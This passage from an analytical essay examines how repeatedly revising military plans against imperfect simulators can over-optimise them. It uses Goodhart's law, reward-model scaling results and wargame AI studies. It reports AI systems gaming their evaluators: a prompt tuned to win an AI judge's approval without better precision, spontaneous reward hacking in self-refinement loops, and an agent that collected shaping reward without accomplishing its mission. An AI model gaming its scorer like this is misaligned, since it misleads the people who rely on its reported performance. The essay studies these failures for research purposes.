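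Muratore and colleagues prove that a closely related estimate shrinks, on average, as the number of simulators grows. But they assume that reality comes from the same range of conditions as the simulators. If no simulator includes engine noise, for example, sentries won't hear trucks in any of them, and averaging over a thousand simulators won't correct the error.

They also tested policies on two real balancing machines. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with a ball on a plate and in all 10 trials with a pole on a cart. Policies trained across randomised simulators mostly worked. The machines are simple and their physics is well understood, which makes the single-simulator failures more worrying for combat models.

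### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed, but errors in software can follow a different pattern. A simulator may score nearly every plan accurately and be badly wrong about a few, such as those that park trucks where its rules make them undetectable.

Suppose a simulator scores 99% of plans exactly right, while the other 1% trigger a flaw that gives them a large bonus. If several plans get a bonus, the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its real quality, because the bonuses vary so much. If no plan in the batch triggers the flaw, the best plan wins. Otherwise the winner is, on average, an ordinary plan with a real value of 0.

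| Plans tried | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Winner's expected real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With ten plans, this simulator is more useful than the one with σ = 1, which gave 1.09. With 1,000 plans, the top-scoring plan is no better than one picked at random, even though its score is higher than with fewer plans. Spot checks would probably miss the problem, because if planners could compare 20 randomly chosen plans with reality, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 scores were exactly right.

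This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. It proves that the effect of selection depends heavily on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, stricter selection first raises the real value, then lowers it to what you would get with no selection.

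By their rule of thumb for such errors, if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to normally distributed errors, so a planner needs some idea of the simulator's worst mistakes to use them.

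If the plans' real values instead have heavier tails than the simulator's errors, a very high score usually belongs to a plan that really is exceptional. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart. It could apply if a few plans are brilliant and the simulator is never far wrong.

Military scores often have natural limits, which also limit how far a simulator can overstate them. A success rate, for example, can't go above 100%. But a limited error can still put a worse plan first. If the best plan found without exploiting simulator flaws scores 85%, a flaw that gives 100% to a plan with a real success rate of 50% is enough to rank that plan above it.

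El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built an example in which the measure is itself a simulation with one wrong parameter. It simulates a user whose tastes drift towards whatever an algorithm recommends, but it underestimates the drift because the parameter is set to 50 instead of its true value of 5. Although the measured and true results had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the candidate with the best measured result, 61,099, had a true result of 986. The best true result available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang designed the example to illustrate the danger and don't present it as evidence of how common it is.

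### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The S = V + E model doesn't explain where large errors come from. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail under selection, each with a counterpart in military planning.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the model above with normal errors. Selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it is also the easiest form of Goodhart to correct for, because shrinking the score is enough.

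*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the search reaches conditions where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a simulator's formula for truck speed may have been fitted to roads with slopes of up to 10%. The formula works well for ordinary plans, but a search may find a plan that sends trucks over a 25% slope, where the formula gives nonsensical speeds. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

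In *causal Goodhart*, planners change something that correlated with success but didn't cause it. Suppose convoys that kept radio silence arrived more often, but only because experienced crews tended to keep silent. If the simulator's score rises with silence itself, the cycle of simulation and revision will impose silence on novice crews, which will raise the plan's score without improving their chances of arriving.

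In *adversarial Goodhart*, another party with different goals acts in ways that make the measure fail. Manheim and Garrabrant mostly discuss regulators and the people they regulate, but in war the other party is the enemy.

### A best reply to the wrong opponent

In game theory, a best reply is the strategy that does best against a particular opposing strategy. A cycle that revises plans against a scripted enemy is searching for a best reply to the script.

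The previous convoy-and-patrol game had two roads. Now add a third option, in which the convoy sends a scout ahead and then picks a road. Scouting takes time, so this plan succeeds 70% of the time wherever the patrol goes. (The figures are again invented.)

| Convoy's plan | Patrol watches the valley, as scripted | Patrol watches the ridge | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 40% | 90% | 40% |
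| Ridge road | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Scout first, then choose | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A cycle that plays only against the script would drop the scouting plan early, because the ridge road scores higher. But the scouting plan is the robust strategy, because it has the best worst case. Its worst case is even better than the 65% guaranteed by tossing a coin to choose a road.

A robust plan isn't always the right choice, since this one gives up 20 percentage points if the script is accurate. If the staff think the patrol will watch the valley, as scripted, with probability p, the ridge road's chance of success is 40 + 50p percent. That is better than the robust plan's 70% only when p is above 0.6. A cycle with one scripted enemy in effect sets p to 1, though nobody has decided to be that confident.

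The enemy can also lower p, since a real patrol may notice the convoys and move to the ridge. In the S = V + E model, by contrast, the error is independent of the plan's quality, and nobody is trying to increase it.

### Why feedback finds flaws faster

The tables for 10, 100 and 1,000 plans are based on best-of-n, which means writing the plans independently and then picking the best. The plan–simulate–revise cycle instead uses each plan's result to write the next one, which can be much faster.

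Exploiting a flaw in the simulator might require four details of a plan to be right: the departure time, the speed, the spacing between trucks and the halting place. With ten options for each detail, a random search would take 10,000 attempts on average. If each correct detail raised the score a little, planners could change one detail at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. They would then need at most 40 attempts.

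Feedback speeds up the search for real improvements in the same way, so it isn't bad in itself. The risk probably grows in later rounds, because once the cycle has made the obvious real improvements, a larger share of the remaining ways to raise the score may come from simulator error. If a flaw raises the score only when all four details are right, a step-by-step search has no partial gains to guide it there. A critic that reads the replays could still find the flaw if it can work out why one odd run went so well.

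*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of pursuing a score: retraining a model, picking the best of many outputs, and revising a text such as a prompt. In one system already in use, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that didn't change.

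A plan is also a text, so revising it resembles revising a prompt. But word choice won't raise a plan's score in a simulator, while it might if the critic is a language model. Wahi also argues that a more powerful search doesn't always do more damage. The damage depends on where the simulator's errors are as well as on the amount of searching. A search can move far from its starting plan and find only plans that the simulator scores correctly, or it can take one small step and reach a plan that the simulator scores wrongly.

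*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a loop with nearly the same structure as the military one, but without a simulator. A language model wrote an essay, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored it and suggested changes. The writer then revised the essay, and the loop repeated. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria, so the researchers could see whether the two sets of scores diverged. Wahi cites the paper to show that a system can exploit its evaluator without being retrained. Planning systems such as IFPV, which feed simulated results back into the next plan, could therefore have the same problem even if the language model itself stays the same.

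### Measured over-optimisation curves

Researchers have measured over-optimisation most carefully in reward models, which are programs trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of collecting human judgements. They trained smaller models to imitate the gold model, searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the gold model. As the search went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

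For best-of-n, they found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the search has moved from the language model's usual answers. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The KL divergence is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The α term represents the early gains, and the β term represents the damage that eventually overtakes them. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

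Normally distributed errors can't explain these curves. Gao and colleagues derive the same S ÷ (1 + σ²) formula and point out that under it, the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises. They mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike any the reward model learned from.

They also found that, as KL divergence grew, reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised the answers more slowly than best-of-n did. The two methods looked much more alike when measured against the proxy score instead, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. So a method that changes the model is not necessarily more dangerous than one that only picks from its outputs.

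The main weakness of this experiment is that the gold standard was another model, so the curves leave out any difference between that model and real people. Testing a plan in a second combat simulator has the same limitation.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) works out how the true reward can change as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly for the score. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's abstract and a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, both describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but the paper's theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising. For military planning, this means that an imperfect simulator doesn't guarantee over-optimisation. Planners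 also can't tell from the score which case they are in, because the score rises in all four.

The newest result connects the useful amount of search to the amount of real data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

More search brings no gain and risks over-optimisation once the search budget, measured as KL divergence, exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For best-of-n, this budget is close to log n, so the number of candidates worth trying can grow at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

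To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. When the comparisons contained no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. Returns to data diminished steeply, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker than this fit implies, because plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model (99.0% against 99.2%).

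These numbers don't apply directly to combat simulators. A reward model learns everything from examples, while people write most of a combat simulator's rules using physics, trials and judgement. The simulator's errors may therefore be smaller for aircraft flight and larger for enemy behaviour. The general lesson probably still applies, because searching harder can't supply information about real war that the simulator lacks, and real data on large-scale combat are scarce.

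### When the worry is weak

Choosing the top-scoring plan works well if the simulator's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans. With σ = 0.2, 96% of a plan's lead is real, and the best-scoring of 100 plans has an expected real value of 2.46, compared with 2.51 if the simulator were perfect. Errors this small might be realistic for questions such as whether trucks have enough fuel for a route, but they are less likely for questions that depend on what the enemy will do.

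Scoring fewer plans also limits the harm. Even with σ = 1, a staff that scores three plans and picks the best should expect a score of 1.20 and a real value of 0.60, so the overstatement is about a quarter of what it would be with 1,000 plans. Three plans are much less likely to trigger a rare flaw, with a chance of about 3% in the example where 1% of plans trigger one.

An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their ranking, as in Wahi's example of a score that is always too high by a constant. If a simulator scores every convoy 15 points too high because it leaves out bad weather, the cycle will still choose the right road. But the commander may trust the inflated score and send the convoy on a night when it should have stayed at the depot.

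## Experiments in which AI plans are scored by a simulator

Most published experiments use the simulator only to grade finished plans. This can show whether an AI writes good plans for that simulator, but not what happens to the plans when the AI keeps revising them. To measure that, researchers would have to let the AI revise a plan over many rounds of simulator results, then test the final version in a simulator, or against an opponent, that played no part in the revisions, which hardly any published experiment does.

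### COA-GPT

The planning tool COA-GPT, which US Army researchers took to Fort Irwin in 2026, began as a laboratory experiment with much older models. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 write plans for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. One version was given only text, and the other was also given a map. The prompt contained short extracts from Army doctrine, the mission, the terrain, and the type and exact position of every friendly and enemy unit.

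Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model gave each unit one order at the start, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its order until the battle ended. The game's built-in AI ran the enemy, whose ground units went to fixed positions at three crossings and whose aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

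A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each that retreated across a bridge. The mission was to seize the objective, but the score included no points for doing so. Destroying an enemy unit also offset the loss of a friendly one, so a unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed earned the same 10 points as one that crossed and survived without destroying anything.

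Each plan could be revised twice. The revisions followed two instructions from people, the same for every plan, and did not use simulator results. The first instruction was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scouts to one named bridge and split the other ground units into two groups, which would advance on the enemy's artillery. The average score rose and results became more consistent. But the instructions were specific to this battle, so the gain shows that the model could follow good advice, not that it could find a better plan by itself.

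Even without this feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than every reinforcement-learning agent in the comparison. The version with the map scored about the same as those agents at first and higher after feedback. The best variant averaged 3.4% below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The strongest reinforcement-learning agent needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds.

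The expert had an advantage because they could use a mouse and keyboard to redirect units throughout the battle. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the trained agents or the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit received only one order. That is plausible, but the score also gave little reason to avoid losses.

For each variant, the researchers simulated five plans ten times each. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give much the same result, and the effective sample size of the 50 runs is closer to five than to 50. The researchers tested every plan in the same scenario against the same scripted enemy, and left other terrain and a less predictable enemy to future work.

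### How IFPV writes and tests a plan

*IFPV*, from Zhengzhou University in China, divides the work of writing a plan among several AI agents. A Pathfinder proposes routes, and an Analyst runs a quick forward simulation of each one to estimate the chance of success, the losses and the time needed. A Planner then turns the routes into timed orders for bombers and fighters.

A rule-based Validator checks the orders for breaches of hard limits, such as ammunition. If it finds any, it sends a list of them back to the Planner, which repairs the plan and resubmits it. This revision loop catches orders that are impossible, but not orders that are possible and likely to fail, such as one that will probably get the bomber shot down.

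The finished plan goes into a simulator called ACTS, where bombers try to destroy a command centre while fighters escort them and suppress the air defences. The title of *IFPV* promises "high-fidelity" verification, but ACTS is two-dimensional and a battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. If a weapon has a basic hit probability p and a range R, its chance of hitting a target at distance d is:

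hit probability = p × (α + β × (1 − d ÷ R)), if d is no more than R

Here α and β are constants that add up to 1. If p is 0.8 and α and β are both 0.5, the chance of a hit is 80% at point-blank range, 40% at the edge of the range and zero just beyond it. Repeated revision would tend to push routes to just outside these circles. Real missiles have no such sharp boundary, since their reach depends on the target's height, speed and heading, so some of that safety would exist only in ACTS.

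The full version of the simulated opponent uses Qwen3-8B, a small language model that the researchers trained further on flight paths from ACTS. It predicts where the attacking aircraft will go and directs the defences accordingly. Giving extra weight to important aircraft such as bombers during training cut the average prediction error from 0.31 to 0.16 map units. But the model learned to predict movement in ACTS, so this accuracy does not show that it behaves like a real enemy.

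*IFPV* ranks plans by a plan quality score:

score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

Cost combines aircraft losses and ammunition, and deviation measures how far the aircraft stray from their planned paths. The paper gives no values for the three weights, although they determine how many lost aircraft one extra success offsets.

The main result is that dividing the work among agents raised the success rate to 0.86, from 0.72 for a single language model writing the plan in one step. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the number given in the appendix, the gain in success rate is about 2.5 times its standard error. But the researchers made this comparison against a simpler opponent, called No_Brain, and did not repeat it against the full one.

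Against the full opponent, the system succeeded in 61% of battles. Among the other language models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded in 49%, GLM-5 in 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 3%. The lead over Gemini is roughly twice its standard error, so the system probably writes better plans for ACTS, though a success rate of 61% is much less impressive than 86%.

GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, was a surprisingly weak opponent. When it ran the defences in the easier scenario, Gemini's plans succeeded every time, compared with 59% against No_Brain and 48% against the full opponent. Qwen3's plans succeeded 67% of the time against GLM-5, 7% against No_Brain and 4% against the full opponent. The 67% may come from as few as three battles, because the averages published with it, such as 0.67 aircraft lost and 62.33 shots fired, are all multiples of one third. Still, tuning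 Gemini's plans against GLM-5 would have provided no failures to learn from.

None of the experiments in *IFPV* uses the final simulation report to revise a plan, although the paper calls its workflow a closed loop and suggests that the report can serve as feedback for writing better plans. The system makes its rule-based repairs before the battle, and the plan stays fixed while the opponent reacts to it. The experiments therefore show how well the system's first finished plans perform, but not whether revising them against ACTS would improve them or fit them to ACTS.

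### Seven plans against three opponents

One experiment in *IFPV* shows how much a plan's score depends on the opponent. The researchers ran seven plans against an opponent with no learned model, one with a model trained in the ordinary way, and the full opponent, whose training gave bombers extra weight. The last column of the table below comes from a separate case study that ranked seven plans by simulation.

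| Plan | No learned model | Ordinary learned model | Full opponent | Case-study rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 6 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 5 |
| 4 | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 4 |
| 6 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 1 |
| 7 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 7 |
| Average | 71.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% | |

Plan 3 scores highest against the first opponent, at 84.0%, but falls to 53.3% against the full opponent. Plan 1 scores highest against the second opponent, at 90.0%, and also falls to 53.3% against the full one. Much of each fall may be chance, so the falls are weak evidence that either plan exploited a weakness in the opponent it did best against.

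The published percentages are consistent with 50 runs per plan in the first column, 10 in the second and 15 in the third, because the figures are all multiples of 2%, 10% and one fifteenth respectively. This inference conflicts with the appendix, which gives 100 repetitions, but 100 runs cannot produce a success rate of 53.3%.

With these run counts, Plan 3's 84.0% has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and its 53.3% has one of 12.9. Its fall of 30.7 points has a standard error of 13.9, a ratio of 2.2, and the ratio for Plan 1's fall of 36.7 points is 2.3. These falls are weaker evidence of a real decline than the ratios suggest, because the plans stand out for having come top, and top scores are usually partly due to luck. If someone had picked either plan in advance, its fall would be fairly good evidence.

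Plan 3's fall splits into three roughly equal parts:

- *Luck.* The seven success rates against the first opponent have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and sampling noise alone would produce about 6.3. Only about a third of the variance therefore comes from real differences between the plans. Shrinking Plan 3's lead to match gives an expected success rate of about 76% in a long rerun, 8 points below its score.
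- *A tougher opponent.* The average of all seven plans drops by 11 points against the full opponent, about twice the standard error of that drop.
- *The remainder.* Another 11 points are left. Plan 3 may have suited the first opponent in particular, but this is less than one standard error of a 15-run result, so it could also be chance.

Luck probably accounts for even more of Plan 1's fall, about 19 points. Another 10 come from the tougher opponent, which leaves only 7. With ten runs per plan, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13.9 points, and the actual figure is 14.1, so the second column contains almost no information about which plan is best.

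The plans' success rates against the full opponent differ by less than chance alone would typically produce, so Plan 7's lead there is weak evidence that it is the best plan. Running each plan 1,000 times against each opponent would have brought every standard error below 1.6 percentage points and shown whether any plan's success depended on facing a particular opponent.

The case study ranks Plan 7 last in simulation and describes it as failing under concentrated fire, although it has the highest success rate against the full opponent. Plan 6, with a success rate of 60.0%, ranks first. *IFPV* doesn't explain the conflict. The quality score also counts losses and deviation, so a plan with high losses or deviation could succeed often and still rank low. The two experiments may also have used different sets of seven plans.

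If the plans are the same in both experiments, their average of 71.1% against the opponent with no learned model is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 86% and almost identical to the 72% for a single language model. The scenarios may have differed in difficulty, but the paper doesn't specify how difficult they were in either experiment. Either way, the size of the headline gain seems to depend on which plans and scenarios the researchers chose.

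### Planners that receive the results

Other military studies also automate only part of the cycle. In *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 assigned tasks to the pieces in a wargame, while GPT-3.5 spoke for each piece and could object. GPT-4 kept replanning until the objections stopped, with no set number of rounds. The revisions were therefore based on GPT-3.5's objections rather than on defeats in the wargame.

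*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) automated the critic's part. Zhang and Li, who worked at the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, had language models read the records of five simulated cases, with ten trials each, and write reports that included suggestions for both sides. Three people and three chatbots graded the reports on accuracy, completeness, usefulness and layout. Nobody tested the suggestions by putting them back into the simulator.

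A critic also has to understand the battle it is reading about. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions drawn from real wargame replays. People scored 85.9% on analysing complex situations, and the best of four AI models scored 37.5%. Those models are now well out of date, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The experiment closest to a full cycle used a game of capture the flag at sea, with three vessels on each side. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), from Baidu and several universities, had a language model rewrite the program that controls one team. In each of 400 rounds, the model received the current program and its results against each opponent, then returned a complete new version for the simulator to play. Like a trained policy, the program covers any situation that comes up in the game, but people can read it as they can read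 a plan.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of running this loop. Two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, tuned their programs against a fixed set of five opponents. The third, their own system FAMOU, also added its best programs to the set of opponents, gave more weight to the hardest opponent, and replayed promising programs in longer tests. Li and colleagues then tested each system's best program against the original five opponents and five others that none of the systems had used.

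With the same language model, ShinkaEvolve won 78.0% of games against the opponents used for revision and FAMOU 74.3%. Against unseen opponents, ShinkaEvolve won 34.2% and FAMOU 61.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs. The difference against the opponents used for revision is well within the variation between runs, but the difference against unseen opponents is about five times its standard error. A team that tested only against the opponents used for revision would have chosen ShinkaEvolve, which did much worse against unseen ones.

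ShinkaEvolve probably did worse against the unseen opponents because it had fitted its programs to the five it kept meeting. The unseen opponents may also have been harder, but the rough strength ratings in the paper don't suggest this, and it would not explain why FAMOU's performance fell so much less. OpenEvolve, which also used a fixed set of opponents, won only 31.2% of its games against the unseen five.

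Revision still improved performance overall. ShinkaEvolve's final score across all ten opponents was 0.437, three times the best starting program's 0.145. The language model also invented useful tactics, such as trying out 23 headings and looking 1.5 seconds ahead before each move. The published learning curves combine familiar and unseen opponents, so they can't show whether performance against the unseen ones peaked and then fell, which would be over-optimisation.

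Noise was also a serious problem. In early tests, scores based on three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores based on 20 to 40 games, barely better than choosing at random. Removing the longer tests from FAMOU cut its score from 0.521 to 0.385, the largest drop from removing any one component. But the researchers ran each reduced version only once, and scores from separate runs of the complete system with that language model had a standard deviation of 0.108, so the ranking of the components could easily be due to chance.

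Improvement also came in bursts. One FAMOU run jumped from 0.377 to 0.617 at round 200 after a long plateau, and another rose from 0.54 to 0.77 between rounds 340 and 380. A rule that stopped the search after five rounds without improvement, to avoid over-optimisation, would probably have missed these gains.

A program from FAMOU then entered a 2026 competition, where it came third in simulation and first on physical hardware. This is the only result among these language-model studies from outside a simulator. It shows that the program still worked on real machines, and Li and colleagues treat it as proof of transfer. But a ranking only compares the program with its rivals, which may have lost more of their performance in the move to hardware. The order of the entries also changed between the two contests, so the simulation ranking did not fully predict the hardware ranking.

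### A game with no simulator error

In simulated capture the flag, both the opponents and the physics can introduce errors. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more short programs share a virtual computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The contest takes place entirely inside the virtual machine, so the machine's rules can't differ from reality, and only the choice of opponent can mislead the search.

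*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and alter Core War programs. For each of 294 programs written by people, the researchers ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations for one that could beat it. The search used the results of the battles to decide which programs to keep and alter further, but did not give those results to the model.

Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but individually they did so against only 27.9% on average. Each search had mostly found a good answer to one opponent. Tuning against that opponent still produced some general skill, since the programs the model wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. The improvement is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest because the 27.9% includes ties.

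When Kumar and colleagues continued the search in rounds, with each new program facing the winners of earlier rounds, the programs gradually improved against human-written opponents they had not faced before. One program beat or tied 84.5% of those opponents.

| Study | What prompted revisions | Revision rounds | Test beyond the conditions used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goecks and Waytowich | Two fixed instructions from people | 2 | None |
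| *IFPV* | Broken rules | Not stated | Three opponents, all in ACTS |
| Sun and colleagues | Objections from other AI agents | Until objections stopped | No second simulator |
| Zhang and Li | Nothing | 0 | None |
| Li and colleagues | Simulator results | 400 | Five unseen opponents, then hardware |
| Kumar and colleagues | Scores used to select programs | 1,000 per opponent | Unseen human-written programs |

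None of these studies tested a finished plan in a second combat simulator. The two that used simulator results for revision are the furthest from military planning, since one concerns a sport and the other a programming puzzle. The opponents' habits in these two studies can still mislead a search as a scripted enemy's can, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real planning system.

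### Trained agents in military simulators

*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes an agent trained to play the enemy. After 17,587 practice battles, the agent won 91% of 200 test battles against a stronger force in an air scenario, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

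Here, finding the best reply to one particular opponent is useful, because the agent is meant to show planners how an enemy might beat them. But the simulator doesn't model fuel, morale or fatigue, so a simulated enemy could win with an attack that real crews could not sustain. The planners might then change a sound plan to guard against an attack that can't happen.

A US Army prototype shows how a score can rise while the mission fails. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained an agent to lead a squad of about ten soldiers in an attack on an enemy squad. The agent earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed. To guide the agent towards the fight, the scoring system also added 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and subtracted only 0.0008 for each that took it further away.

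The standard version settled at an average reward of 7.75 without killing any enemies. Two variants scored higher, at 8.20 and 8.66, and also killed no enemies. The only variant that killed any scored 2.04, although its reward is not fully comparable because Corbett had removed the points for individual kills and losses.

Corbett attributes this to the agents settling too early on a mediocre solution. The reward values may have made that solution attractive, because an agent could earn about as much by approaching the enemy as by winning. If the agent made a decision at each of an episode's 5,000 steps and always moved closer, it would earn 10 points. Killing ten enemies and destroying their squad would earn 9.5 points and end the episode.

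Better reward values might fix this, but the simulator would still be unrealistic. The battle takes place in a virtual copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, and the simulated soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them. An agent that learned to win there would therefore have learned to attack a village whose defenders never go indoors.

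## Tests of simulated opponents and AI critics

Anyone who looks at the virtual village can see that its defenders stay outdoors. A language model's habits are harder to spot, because it can produce a plausible reason for almost any move. Researchers have looked for these habits by giving models and people the same problem and comparing the answers. The comparison can show where an AI opponent departs from human players and whether an AI critic notices what human planners notice, but it doesn't show how a real enemy would fight.

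### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts and three OpenAI models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts worked in 48 teams, each advising the president as the US National Security Council. In the game, an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. On the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The game then had the president use the weapon, which misfired and caused Chinese casualties. On the second move, the teams responded to China's reaction.

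Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 separate games rather than playing against the experts. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 chose the action and how often the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the rates for a fairly common action could differ by up to about 18 percentage points without a standard test detecting it, so these counts probably overstate the agreement.

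On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to choose the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. On the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and it did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis.

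Teams of human experts that began with de-escalatory actions still chose aggressive ones on the second move 65% of the time (plus or minus about 14 points), compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. If the gap between GPT-4o and the experts is real, a planning cycle that used GPT-4o as the enemy would undervalue plans that begin with restraint, because restraint would seem to achieve less than it does with people.

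An essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames produce "fundamentally, human data", because players bring their own knowledge, beliefs and tolerance for risk. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether personality affected simulated players by describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath. They found no significant difference in what the teams did, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to simulate a particular enemy. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when the researchers told the model that they should.

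All three models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at staying in character. The test is still useful because it shows whether describing a different commander changes how the simulated enemy behaves. If it doesn't, the staff is simulating only one opponent.

### Where escalation comes from

Later experiments have made the evidence less clear. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two AI-run nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because an earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. At first, the two sides held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, Red was given the explicit objective of settling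 the dispute on its own terms, and the two sides fought a nuclear war.

There are at least three explanations for AI escalation. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which they say contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the design of the game, especially the goals it gives the players. They ran each set-up only a few times and say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players initially had no set goals and could write any move instead of picking from a menu.

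League and Dawson propose an experiment of a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, varying only the goals and the format of the moves. The experiment would be cheap, and its result would matter for planning because the enemy in a planning simulator nearly always has an explicit objective, such as stopping a convoy. If they are right, one sentence in the prompt could determine how ruthless that enemy is, and the staff would be setting this without realising it.

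League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They interpret this as the model reciting history instead of reasoning about the situation. Repeatedly revising Russia's plan against this opponent would soon produce one that puts all Russian forces on the border in 1812. That plan would score very well, but the score would not show how to fight an enemy who responds to the situation.

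### An Arctic rival that was too reasonable

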